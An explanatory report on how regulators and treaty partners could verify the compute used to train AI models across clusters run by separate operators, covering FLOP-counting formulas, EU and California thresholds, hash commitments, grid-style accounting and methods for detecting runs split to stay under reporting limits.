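# Verifying how AI compute is used across clusters run by different organisations

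## What has to be verified, and why separate operators make it harder

Verifying AI compute means checking from outside how large installations of AI chips have been used. Compute is the arithmetic that chips perform for AI work, measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. A regulator may want to know whether a company trained a model above a legal threshold without reporting it. Two governments that had agreed on limits would each want to check that the other is keeping to them. The company or state whose claims need checking is the prover, and the party that checks them is the verifier.

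The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* explains that much of this work starts from chips because they are physical and countable, while data and algorithms are easy to copy, and because one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe more than twenty mechanisms in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, but warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

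### How many chips train one model

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training repeats one step many times. In each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, compare its predictions with the words that came next, calculate what small change to each weight would have reduced the error (the gradient), and apply those changes.

A frontier model does not fit on one chip, so developers divide the work across a cluster, a group of AI chips joined by fast links into one installation. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, describes the usual ways to divide it. Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different slice of the batch. Tensor parallelism splits the multiplications inside one layer, and pipeline parallelism puts different layers on different chips. Developers combine all three. At the end of every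 step, the copies exchange gradients and make the same update before any of them starts the next step.

*Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio, where hundreds of thousands of chips in several buildings work as a single machine and a fault on one host can slow or stop the whole job. Meta is both the operator (the organisation that runs the cluster and sets its rules on access, logging and data retention) and the developer (the organisation that trains the model). A verifier would still have to decide whether to believe Meta, but would know whose records to ask for.

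### Why runs spread over several sites

Developers split training runs across several sites mainly because of electricity. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) estimate that the largest runs at the time used well over 100 megawatts, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which few places can supply. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same for Gemini. According to *multicluster training*, an online engineering note, Google gave each group of 4,096 chips its own copy of the model and synchronised the copies within and between data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run at 23 gas power plants along 4,800 km of fibre, which Epoch judges technically feasible.

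The main contribution of Kryś and his co-authors is a distinction that the field often blurs. In distributed training, one central entity coordinates chips at several distant places; GPT-4.5 is their example. In decentralised training, many contributors supply the chips and no central entity coordinates them. Their example is INTELLECT-1, which the start-up Prime Intellect trained on machines on different continents, synchronising over the internet only once every 38 minutes. It was an imperfect case, since no training protocol had become fully decentralised when they wrote. (Epoch's "decentralized" run over 23 sites is distributed in this vocabulary.)

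The distinction between distributed and decentralised training matters to a verifier because a distributed run has a coordinator who can be made to answer questions, and a fully decentralised one might not. But it doesn't account for who holds the records. A developer who rents clusters from four cloud companies and coordinates them centrally is doing distributed training, yet four organisations hold the records.

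The clearest working example of a run across separate operators comes from public research. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) describes training one small model, with 0.6 billion weights, on three supercomputers up to 7,400 km apart: Snellius, which has Nvidia chips, and LUMI and Frontier, which have AMD chips. The three share no network or file system, and each has its own job queue.

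Their method relaxes the lockstep. Each site takes the current weights w, trains alone for 100 steps, and sends back the difference Δ between its new weights and w, along with the amount of text it used. The coordinator then computes

v = w + 0.7 × (p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + p₃Δ₃)

where each p is that site's share of the text. It adds a further push in the direction of recent change, and sends the result out as the next starting point. So every stretch of work at a site begins from weights that arrived from elsewhere. Snellius cannot reproduce even its own share of the run from its own files unless it kept what the coordinator sent.

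The model predicted text less accurately than the same model trained at one site, with a perplexity of 34.7 against 28.2 (lower is better). Palanciyan and colleagues call the approach "operational rather than competitive", and they tested it at only one small scale.

Commercial developers already depend on several operators, though more loosely. The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* reports that Anthropic trains its Claude models on Amazon, Google and Nvidia chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*, Anthropic has also leased all of Colossus 1, a cluster of over 220,000 chips, from its rival SpaceX, mainly to serve users. Neither example shows a single frontier training run spanning two companies' machines, but there is an incentive to attempt one. RAND's *Pooling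 Europe's compute* reports that Europe had capacity equivalent to about 123,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the start of 2026, scattered over clusters too small for frontier work. Combining them would require distributed training.

### The four claims a verifier has to check

Baker and colleagues break the problem into four claims. If all four are true, no large-scale use of AI chips has broken the rules. They use "large-scale" to mean thousands of high-end chips running for months, so small violations are out of scope.

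- Declared uses are as claimed. A prover might report a run with half the data it really used, or report one run as three unrelated ones. The remedies here are activity logs and training transcripts (the checkpoints, data, code and settings needed to repeat a run), re-execution of samples of the work, and methods for linking the parts of a split run. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a statement is true and reveal nothing else, could do the same job, as could attestation, a signed statement by a chip about what it ran.
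- Declared uses comply with the rules. A developer can honestly report a model that lacks a required safety test. Adding up compute across clusters belongs here when the rule is a compute limit. Other rules call for tests on the model or its data, which a trusted execution environment (a protected area of a processor) could run without exposing either.
- Known data centres are fully accounted for. A declared cluster might do extra work at night. Network taps, which copy or fingerprint the traffic on a cable, and power meters could show activity that no declaration explains. Attestation could serve here too.
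- No large stock of chips is hidden. This needs chip registries and inspections, satellite images, whistleblowers and intelligence services.

A prover who wants to cheat will break the claim that the verifier checks worst, so the system is only as strong as the weakest of the four checks. Suppose a verifier would catch a breach of any of the first three claims nine times in ten, but a hidden cluster only one time in five. The system would then catch a careful cheater about one time in five, even with better logs.

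A prover could violate two claims slightly, doing some unreported work at a known site and some at a hidden one, and stay below the threshold on each. Having several operators makes this problem worse. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as halving the threshold for each check.

Few of these methods are ready to use. Their analysis draws on published literature and 18 expert interviews, and they expect that the chip-based and sensor-based checks could still be circumvented until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, though it is unclear how well they would work. The UK AI Security Institute has already piloted one of the methods, confidential safety testing, with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on existing protected hardware.

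### What differs between operators

Re-running a sample of training is fairly simple in principle inside one company, because the original type of chip and the original software are at hand. A verifier working across operators may not have access to either. Different kinds of chip round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so even an honest re-run gives slightly different weights, and the verifier has to decide how much difference to accept. Mixing kinds of chip also makes it harder to measure how much compute was put to use. In one test by Palanciyan and colleagues, the faster site finished early and then sat idle for 75% of the phase. Rebalancing the work cut the idle share to 8%, but a verifier who measured compute by multiplying chips by hours would have seen no difference.

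Even a single owner can struggle with mixed hardware. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays on the links and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

Logs are the next difficulty. One company can usually look up a run by its name, but separate operators record individual jobs, and only the developer sees which jobs make up a run. When Palanciyan and colleagues planned a longer run on LUMI and Snellius, their scheduler projected 108 jobs on one machine and 16 on the other, because each site limits how long a job may last. The records at either site need not show that these 124 jobs trained one model. Operators may also keep records for different lengths of time. If one keeps its job records for a year and another deletes them after a month, an inquiry in the sixth month will find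 only the first operator's records, and the gap won't show whether anyone was dishonest.

A single company's auditors could quickly inspect the files on its own clusters, but customer confidentiality blocks that check on rented ones. The weights, data and code on a rented cluster belong to the developer, who has good reason to keep them from the operator. dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026), citing reports on a leaked filing, says that the big cloud companies increasingly see Anthropic as a competitor. Operators in that position are also unlikely to want to show each other their customer records.

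National law can prohibit a verification method even if everyone involved would accept it. *ScaleAcross* (2026) lists data-sovereignty rules among the reasons for distributing a training run, because the training data can stay in its own country while only weights or gradients cross the border. The same rules could stop a verifier from gathering the data in one place to re-run the work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says developers can avoid checks that depend on where the hardware is by renting capacity in another jurisdiction.

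Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that governments could cope with decentralised training, since few companies own large numbers of chips and cloud operators already collect data on their clients' utilisation and network traffic. A government programme for sharing those data would make it hard to split a run unnoticed. Kryś and colleagues are more worried, but they too think that detection depends on providers sharing information. The two sources disagree mostly about whether that sharing will happen. If it does, Transformer's case looks sound for the largest runs.

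### Three levels of distrust

How much evidence a verifier needs depends on who might be lying. If the operators are honest, the problem is incompatible records, and ordinary bookkeeping solves much of it. Palanciyan and colleagues' coordinator kept a ledger of which site had which block of training data. Over 23.8 hours, Frontier completed 1,181 blocks, LUMI 649 and Snellius 215, which add up to the coordinator's total of 2,045. Sites dropped out four times, and the ledger returned their unfinished blocks to the pool. But the ledger was built to survive crashes, and the coordinator accepts a site's report that a block is finished without checking it.

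A firm that wants to avoid a rule may practise compute structuring, which means splitting work so that no piece reaches a reporting threshold. Separate operators partly help here, because a developer can alter its own logs but would need accomplices to alter those of three cloud companies. The cloud companies may also be at fault. Baker and colleagues propose to settle blame by requiring operators to report violations. An operator is better placed than an outside verifier to notice a violation on its own machines, so failing to report one would count against it.

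That help largely disappears between rival states. A government may be able to direct every operator on its territory, in which case three matching sets of records are no better evidence than one. The verifier may also distrust the chips that produce the evidence, and the prover may suspect that the verifier's instruments are there to spy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert opinion on hardware-based verification between such states ranges from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

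Perfect security may be more than a verifier needs, even there. A state that has signed an agreement usually wants to keep the benefits of appearing to honour it, so it will cheat only if it expects to stay hidden. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary, a term that Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced in 2007. Cheating does not pay when

p × L > G

where p is the chance of being caught, L the loss that would follow and G the gain from cheating. If getting caught costs ten times what cheating earns, any p above 10% is enough. Repetition favours the verifier as well. A cheater who runs a 10% risk each month has a 72% chance of exposure within a year, if the months are independent.

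They may not be independent. A state can test its methods on a copy of the monitoring equipment and use only those that work. If a government believed a secret training run would bring a decisive advantage, G could exceed any penalty the other side could credibly threaten.

Deterrence is also weaker when a cheater can pass off an anomaly as a malfunction, and several operators with different chips produce many innocent anomalies. Treating each one as a breach would wreck the agreement. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest escalating responses, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to focused investigations, more intrusive checks and temporary pauses of the cluster.

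### How a commitment fixes a record

Nearly every method of checking needs some assurance that the prover did not rewrite its records after learning what the verifier would ask about. The prover could give that assurance by handing over all the records up front, but this would reveal the developer's secrets. A hash commitment gives the same assurance without revealing the records.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that share one. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives a file containing only the word "hello" a fingerprint that begins 2cf24dba. If the first letter is capitalised, the fingerprint begins 185f8db3.

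Suppose an operator sends the verifier a fingerprint of each day's log. Six months later, the verifier picks day 41 at random and asks for only that log, so the other days stay private. The verifier computes the log's fingerprint again, perhaps inside a protected room from which only a pass or fail result may leave. If it matches the fingerprint sent for day 41, the operator has not changed the log since sending it.

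A verifier could work out the contents of a short or predictable record from its fingerprint. If the file holds only the number of chips in use, for example, the verifier could compute the fingerprint of every number up to a million and see which one matches. The operator prevents this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, and reveals the string only when it opens the record.

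A commitment does not prove that a record is true. An operator who writes a false log on day 41 and commits to it the same evening will pass the comparison, so a verifier also needs re-execution or physical measurements.

Hashing is an old technique that takes little compute, and Palanciyan and colleagues already use it to guard against honest mistakes. Each site that joins their run presents a hash of three settings, so that two sites cannot unknowingly number the training data differently. A verifier could extend this to the weights that sites exchange. The sender and receiver would each commit to a hash of the weights transferred, and the two hashes should match. But Palanciyan and colleagues' system can send the same weights either as 310 separate pieces or as one continuous file, which would produce different hashes. Operators would have to agree beforehand on exactly which bytes to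 hash.

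## Adding up the compute of one run over several clusters

A commitment stops an operator from rewriting its records, but someone still has to add up the compute in several clusters' records and compare the total with a legal limit. The arithmetic is short, but the task is difficult because different organisations hold the inputs and laws differ on which operations count as training.

### Two ways to count

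One way is to count from the model. For most language models,

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. The 6 comes from the training step. As a token passes forward through the model, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out the gradient on the way back costs about twice as much, which adds 4. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply the formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, and get 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

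The formula can overstate or understate the compute. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, so P has to be the number of weights used per token. For a model that uses a tenth of its weights per token, setting P to the total number of weights would overstate the compute tenfold.

Very long passages of text cause the opposite error, because 6 × P × D leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another. The European Commission treats this omission as negligible if the parameters far outnumber one twelfth of the tokens in a passage, which is true of practically every language model. The 2020 paper on scaling laws that it cites, by Kaplan and colleagues, sets a much stricter condition, which compares the passage's length with the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) instead of its parameter count. By that paper's formula,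 a model 16,000 numbers wide that trains on passages of 190,000 tokens needs about twice the compute that 6 × P × D gives.

The other way is to count from the hardware:

C = N × H × U × L

Here N is the number of chips, H the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, U the utilisation (the share of peak speed that the workload achieves) and L the time in seconds. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which peak at 989 trillion operations per second. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

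| Input | Who holds it | Why a verifier might doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | The developer | Both are trade secrets, and no operator can confirm them |
| Chips and hours | Each operator, for its own cluster | The operator may not know which jobs belonged to the run |
| Peak speed | The chip maker, on public data sheets | It depends on the number format that the run used |
| Utilisation | The developer's training software | The operator can only estimate it |

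Utilisation is the weakest input. A developer can calculate it from the tokens per second that its software logs. An operator sees how much of the time its chips are busy, but a chip can be busy moving data while it does little arithmetic. Baker and colleagues list predicting the utilisation a given workload should reach on a given cluster as an open research problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report the compute themselves, but these are still only a proposal.

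### What the law counts

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, unless its provider (the company that puts it on the market under its own name) shows otherwise. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission therefore expects an estimate before the main training run begins. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and describes how the provider calculated it.

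The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the changes mostly postponed duties for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The threshold may change, since the Commission must adjust it when technology requires, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

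The Act refers to "cumulative" compute. In its guidelines, the European Commission reads this as all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. Providers may leave out compute used for safety evaluations, for research that only added to staff knowledge, and for training a "parent" model whose outputs were used to train the new one. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

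California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, used the same figure, and O'Gara and colleagues cite it as an early reporting rule. The California count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. The statute does not mention synthetic data and gives neither a counting method nor a margin of error, so two honest counts of the same run can differ.

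In both places, the regulator starts from the developer's own compute figure. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) attributes this to the lack of any technical tool for verifying training.

### Three clusters and one threshold

The following example is invented. A developer trains one model on clusters that belong to three operators.

| Cluster | Chips | Peak speed (FLOP/s) | Utilisation | Days | Compute (FLOP) | Ceiling at 100% utilisation |
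|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 10¹⁵ | 40% | 60 | 6.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| B | 15,000 | 10¹⁵ | 35% | 45 | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |
| C | 10,000 | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 40% | 40 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 6.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 55,000 | | | | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |

For cluster A, the sum is 30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 60 days × 86,400 seconds a day. No operator's share reaches California's 10²⁶, but the run as a whole does. (Anyone doing this sum should calculate each cluster separately. Multiplying the average speed, time and utilisation of all 55,000 chips gives 1.13 × 10²⁶ instead of 1.10 × 10²⁶, because the averages lose track of which chips ran for how long.)

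If the utilisation figures could be wrong by a quarter in either direction (40% might really be 30% or 50%), the total could be anywhere from 8.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶, and the verifier cannot tell whether the run crossed the threshold. Overstating utilisation by about 10% would be enough to change the verdict.

If the errors at the three clusters are independent, some will cancel. A typical error of 25% at each cluster then gives a typical error of about 16% in the sum. The resulting range, 9.3 × 10²⁵ to 1.3 × 10²⁶, still includes the threshold. The errors may well not be independent, because all three utilisation figures could come from the same developer's software.

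The run is clearly over the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Cluster B alone did twice that much, and the whole run did eleven times as much. A rough estimate is good enough when a run is this far from the threshold, which may be why the European Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. For a report of 1.1 × 10²⁶, that margin runs from 7.7 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. California's threshold falls within that range, so an estimate that meets the Commission's standard could still leave it unclear whether the run crossed California's threshold.

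A verifier can narrow the range by using both formulas, since the inputs come from different organisations. Say the developer declares a model that uses all of its 1 trillion parameters for every token and trained on 18.4 trillion tokens. That makes 1.10 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 39% of what the three clusters could have done at full speed, which is in line with the reported utilisation. If the developer had declared 12 trillion tokens, the model-based figure would be 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the implied utilisation only 25%. The verifier could then ask why utilisation was so low, and power readings might help to answer that. The low figure wouldn't prove that the developer lied, because badly matched clusters do waste time.

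The ceiling in the last column doesn't depend on utilisation. If the figures for chips, hours and peak speeds are right, cluster B cannot have passed 10²⁶ by itself, however efficiently it ran. Rival states that distrust each other's software could agree to apply the limit to this ceiling instead of to the estimated compute. They would gain certainty, but the rule would treat this run as two and a half times its real size.

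### Operations that are hard to classify

**Number formats.** Chips can store numbers in 16 bits, 8 bits or fewer, and many run 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit. The European Commission counts operations equally at every precision, so the hardware formula must use the peak speed for the format that the run used. If the figure for cluster C was its 16-bit peak, but the developer trained there in 8-bit at the same utilisation, C's true share was 5.5 × 10²⁵ and the total rises to 1.4 × 10²⁶, even though the chip-hours are the same. Job records should therefore state the format. The model-based formula can be used as a check because it doesn't depend on precision.

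**Duplicated operations.** Chips normally store the intermediate results of the forward pass for the backward pass. To save memory, developers often have the chips discard these results and recalculate them. Full recalculation adds a second forward pass, so the chips perform about 8 × P × D operations instead of 6 × P × D. In the example, they would perform 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, of which 1.1 × 10²⁶ are useful. EU providers don't have to count the extra operations. California's wording leaves the question open, which could matter to a developer whose chips perform 1.07 × 10²⁶ operations, of which 8 × 10²⁵ are useful.

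The same ambiguity affects utilisation. The developer in the example could truthfully report 39% (useful operations) or 52% (all operations). If operators use different definitions, the sum will be meaningless.

When a machine crashes, the run resumes from its last checkpoint and repeats the steps after it. The hardware formula counts both attempts. The model-based formula counts only one if the developer reports just the tokens that contributed to the final model. In the experiment by Palanciyan and colleagues, a site that dropped out could leave a half-finished block of data for another site to repeat, and the ledger would count that block only once.

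Such losses are usually but not always small. If a fault spoiled ten days of cluster A's work and the developer discarded it, excluding those days would lower the total from 1.10 × 10²⁶ to 9.99 × 10²⁵, just under California's threshold. The EU guidelines do not settle whether discarded training steps count either. Providers must count the compute used to generate synthetic text that they then rejected, but may omit failed experiments in generating it, and neither list includes discarded training steps.

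**Synthetic data.** Developers use existing models to write training text for new ones. Writing needs only forward passes, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token. A model with 1 trillion parameters that writes 10 trillion tokens uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as cluster B's whole share. Under the EU guidelines, all of this compute counts even if the developer keeps only the best tenth of the text. A verifier could easily miss this work, because it needs no fast links between clusters and looks like ordinary use of the model. It may also have happened months earlier, at a fourth operator.

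Compute used to generate synthetic data does not count if the data is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. A developer could therefore reduce its total by publishing a data set it generated. A verifier who wants to total all the compute actually used would need a declaration of the work that generated the data, whether or not the data was published.

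**Fine-tuning by another firm.** In the EU, a firm that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider itself only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that is 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the firm cannot learn or estimate the original figure, for instance because the developer keeps it secret, the limit for a systemic-risk model is a third of the legal threshold, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is one eleventh of the limit in the example.

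The rule also misses gradual growth. If three firms modified a model in turn, each adding 30% to the compute of the version it received, the final model would have taken 2.2 times the original compute, but none of the three would have become a provider. In California, a model's total includes the original run, but a "frontier developer" seems to be someone who has personally used, or means to use, enough compute to cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If one firm uses 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations on a model and another adds 10²⁵, the model passes the threshold, but arguably neither firm has a frontier developer's duties.

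Most of these cases would be easier if operators reported every operation their chips performed and the developer then justified each deduction, though no regulator currently requires this. The verifier would start from the number of operations physically performed, and disputes about whether to deduct recalculated results or spoiled weeks of training would concern specific entries in a record.

### Counting the same work twice

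Suppose the developer reports 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for a run and the three operators each report their share of it. A regulator who adds up all four reports counts the run twice and gets 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Resale makes the overcounting worse, because if one cloud company rents cluster C from another and lets it to the developer, all three companies can record the same chip-hours.

To avoid double counting, the organisation that physically runs the chips reports the compute, and the developer's figure serves only for comparison. Each entry names the cluster, chips, period and run. If two entries list the same chips for the same hours, one is a duplicate or an error, unless the jobs shared the chips and their shares total no more than 100%.

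Totals by model won't equal totals by chip, even if the records are perfect. When a developer merges the weights of two models or starts from existing weights, the European Commission adds the compute behind those weights to the new model's total. A base model that took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train can therefore add that full amount to the totals of two successors, although the chips did the work once. Counting the same compute twice is correct for a rule about how capable a model might be, but wrong for a check on whether a data centre has unexplained capacity, which should add up jobs. Baker and colleagues propose such a check, in which declared work has to add up to a total estimated from sensors, but nobody has yet built the full system.

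### How scientific grids pooled their records

Scientists have pooled usage records from independent computing sites for about two decades. The grid that processes data from the Large Hadron Collider joins roughly 170 sites in more than 40 countries, and each site runs its own machines and job queue. Many of these sites, and others in the European grid federation EGI, report their usage through APEL, an accounting system developed at the Rutherford Appleton Laboratory in Britain.

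At each site, APEL's software reads the logs of the local job scheduler and matches every job to the research collaboration that submitted it. It writes a record of each job in a common format, with the site, the start and end times, the processor time and the number of processors. The site signs these records, or monthly summaries of them, and sends them to a central database. A public portal shows the totals by site, country and collaboration.

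A new processor does more work in an hour than an old one, so the system multiplies processor time by a benchmark score. Sites obtain this score by running a standard set of physics programs. A thousand hours at a score of 10 count the same as 500 hours at a score of 20. The grid used the HEP-SPEC06 benchmark for many years and introduced a successor, HEPScore23, in 2023.

Operators of AI clusters could copy much of this. Their common record would need a few more fields, such as the chip type and number format, and would identify the training run instead of the research collaboration. The benchmark is less suited to AI because it measures how fast a processor runs typical physics programs, while the legal thresholds are based on operations performed. An AI version would therefore still need a utilisation figure for each job.

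The grid's accounting also relies on trusting the sites at nearly every step. Each site runs the software that reads the logs and enters its own benchmark score. A signature proves which site sent a record, but not that the job took place as described. The central database can compare its record count with the number a site claims to have sent, which reveals a broken connection but not a job that the site chose to leave out.

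Physics sites have little reason to leave jobs out. They pledge computing power to the experiments each year and want credit for delivering it, and the experiments keep their own job records. A developer near a legal threshold does have a reason to leave jobs out, and an operator that insists on a higher figure than the developer's may lose a customer.

Monthly summaries would suit commercial operators, who do not want to reveal individual jobs, but a verifier can't audit a total on its own. Each operator could send a commitment to the job records along with its total for a run, and let the verifier check a random sample of those records against other evidence.

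## Linking the parts of a run split between providers

The sums for the three-cluster example assumed the verifier knew which jobs belonged to the run. Separate operators' records may not show this, even if every operator is honest, so the verifier needs another way to connect the jobs.

A developer who splits a run to avoid a threshold is engaging in compute structuring, a term from banking. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. To avoid the report, someone might deposit $27,000 in three parts of $9,000. Each deposit is legal on its own, but arranging them to avoid the report is a crime, so banks look for customers whose smaller deposits add up to more than $10,000.

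A developer can split a training run in sequence or in parallel. In a sequential split, one job trains for a while and saves the weights, and another job, perhaps at a different company, continues from them. The clusters may exchange data only once or twice. In a parallel split, several jobs run at the same time on different slices of the data and must exchange updates throughout the run.

### A method for cloud providers

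Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way to find both forms. It rests on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run.
2. Providers can record each job's hardware, duration, network traffic and energy use without reading the customer's code or data.
3. Providers check who their customers are.
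4. Providers report large jobs and their owners to one another or to a central body.
5. A developer wants its model within about 18 months. If detection forces the developer to spread the work over three years or more, the method has succeeded, because the frontier will have moved on.

The assumption about records is well supported. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Heim, Fist and colleagues, explains that providers already hold most of the non-confidential data needed to tell what type of job a customer is running and how much compute it uses. Seferis and Fist concede that reporting between providers is only partly in place.

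Their method starts with a classifier that compares three measurements of each job with thresholds: C for total operations, R for operations per second, and B for the bandwidth between the cluster's machines. If the customer declares a job as training, the classifier labels it "training". Any other job is "training" if it reaches all three thresholds, "potentially training" if it reaches one or two, and "non-training" if it reaches none.

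C must be well below the legal limit, because the parts of a split run are smaller than the whole. For a limit of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴. They give no figure for R, but say it should be low enough that a frontier run kept below it would take at least three to four years. Spreading 10²⁶ operations over three years gives about 10¹⁸ per second, which is the peak speed of roughly 1,100 Nvidia H100s. B should match the speed of the best links between AI chips.

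A developer might try to disguise training, for example by adding fake internet traffic so that it looks like a service for users. Seferis and Fist argue that this will not work because a disguise can only add activity, so the job still has the operations, speed and internal bandwidth that training needs and stays above the thresholds. The argument seems right, but thresholds that catch all disguised training will also catch many chatbots and weather simulations.

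A second algorithm then looks at all of one customer's jobs together:

1. It collects the customer's jobs, at every provider, that could be training.
2. For each period of time, it adds up the compute of jobs that ran one after another.
3. It finds jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data, D, and adds up their compute too.
4. It repeats the sum for combinations of sequential and parallel jobs.
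5. If any total reaches the legal limit, or any combined speed reaches R, it marks the customer for inspection.

To set D, Seferis and Fist multiply the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then reduce the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe.

### The method applied to three clusters

Suppose the developer in the three-cluster example told all three providers that it was running physics simulations. At peak speed, the clusters each perform between 1.5 × 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, at least 15 times R. Their total operations are far above 10²⁴, and they all have fast internal links, so the classifier marks all three jobs as training despite what the developer said.

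If the clusters worked one after another, for 145 days in all, the algorithm adds up their compute even without evidence that the jobs were related. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the limit. If the clusters worked at the same time, the algorithm combines them only if they exchanged more data than D.

The algorithm would have flagged this customer on the first day, along with many innocent customers. Reaching R is enough to trigger an inspection, so anyone who rents 1,100 H100s for an afternoon would be inspected. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms because, they argue, few companies can afford frontier training. However, many more companies can afford to rent 1,100 chips.

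A simple fix would be to add up each customer's compute over a rolling three-year window and inspect only when the total reaches the limit. Anyone who performs 10²⁶ operations in three years must average at least R, so this would catch every run that the speed test was designed to catch. It would give less early warning, though advance bookings of chips could partly make up for that.

The algorithm also treats parallel jobs oddly. It adds up all sequential jobs, so a firm that trained four unrelated models in a row, each with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would face an inspection. But training parts of one model at the same time could avoid inspection if the parts exchanged little data. A verifier could drop D and add up all of a customer's large jobs, whenever they ran. Inspectors would then have to separate related jobs from unrelated ones, perhaps by comparing commitments to the weights that each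 job started and ended with.

The assumption of fewer than ten providers is weaker than it looks because it includes only companies that can host a whole frontier run. A developer who splits a run needs only companies that can each host part of it. Cluster C in the example has 10,000 chips, and far more companies can supply 10,000 chips than 55,000.

Seferis and Fist do not report testing the method on real provider records. They argue from the five assumptions that it works, and they acknowledge that the public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But the customers in those data were not trying to hide anything, and accuracy falls when a run is distributed across providers.

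An accuracy of 95% is also less impressive when training is rare. If one job in a hundred is training, and the classifier correctly identifies 95% of training jobs and 95% of other jobs, about five out of six jobs it marks as training will not be training.

The run by Palanciyan and colleagues on three supercomputers could provide a cheap first trial, with the coordinator's ledger as the answer key.

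### Training with few exchanges

How well traffic reveals a parallel split depends on how much data the parts have to exchange. Researchers have been reducing that amount for years so that training can work over slow links and continue when machines fail.

The method that Palanciyan and colleagues used, with 100 local steps between exchanges, is a form of DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"). Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes the original 2023 version, which allowed up to 500 local steps between exchanges, cutting traffic up to 500-fold with only a small loss in performance. The loss grows with the number of sites, and going from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting the compute by a third.

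Newer methods also make each exchange smaller. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which participants exchanged updates every 30 steps. Each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 weight changes, using 2 bits for each change and 12 bits to identify the weight. That averages 0.22 bits per weight instead of 32, a 146-fold reduction. The participant kept most of what it had not sent and added it to the next round's changes, so little was lost.

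These savings affect the choice of D. Suppose the three clusters in the example trained their 1-trillion-weight model in parallel for 300,000 steps.

| How the clusters exchange updates | Data each cluster sends |
|---|---|
| After every step, at 16 bits per weight | 600,000 terabytes |
| After every 500 steps, at 16 bits per weight | 1,200 terabytes |
| After every 30 steps, compressed as in Covenant-72B | 270 terabytes |

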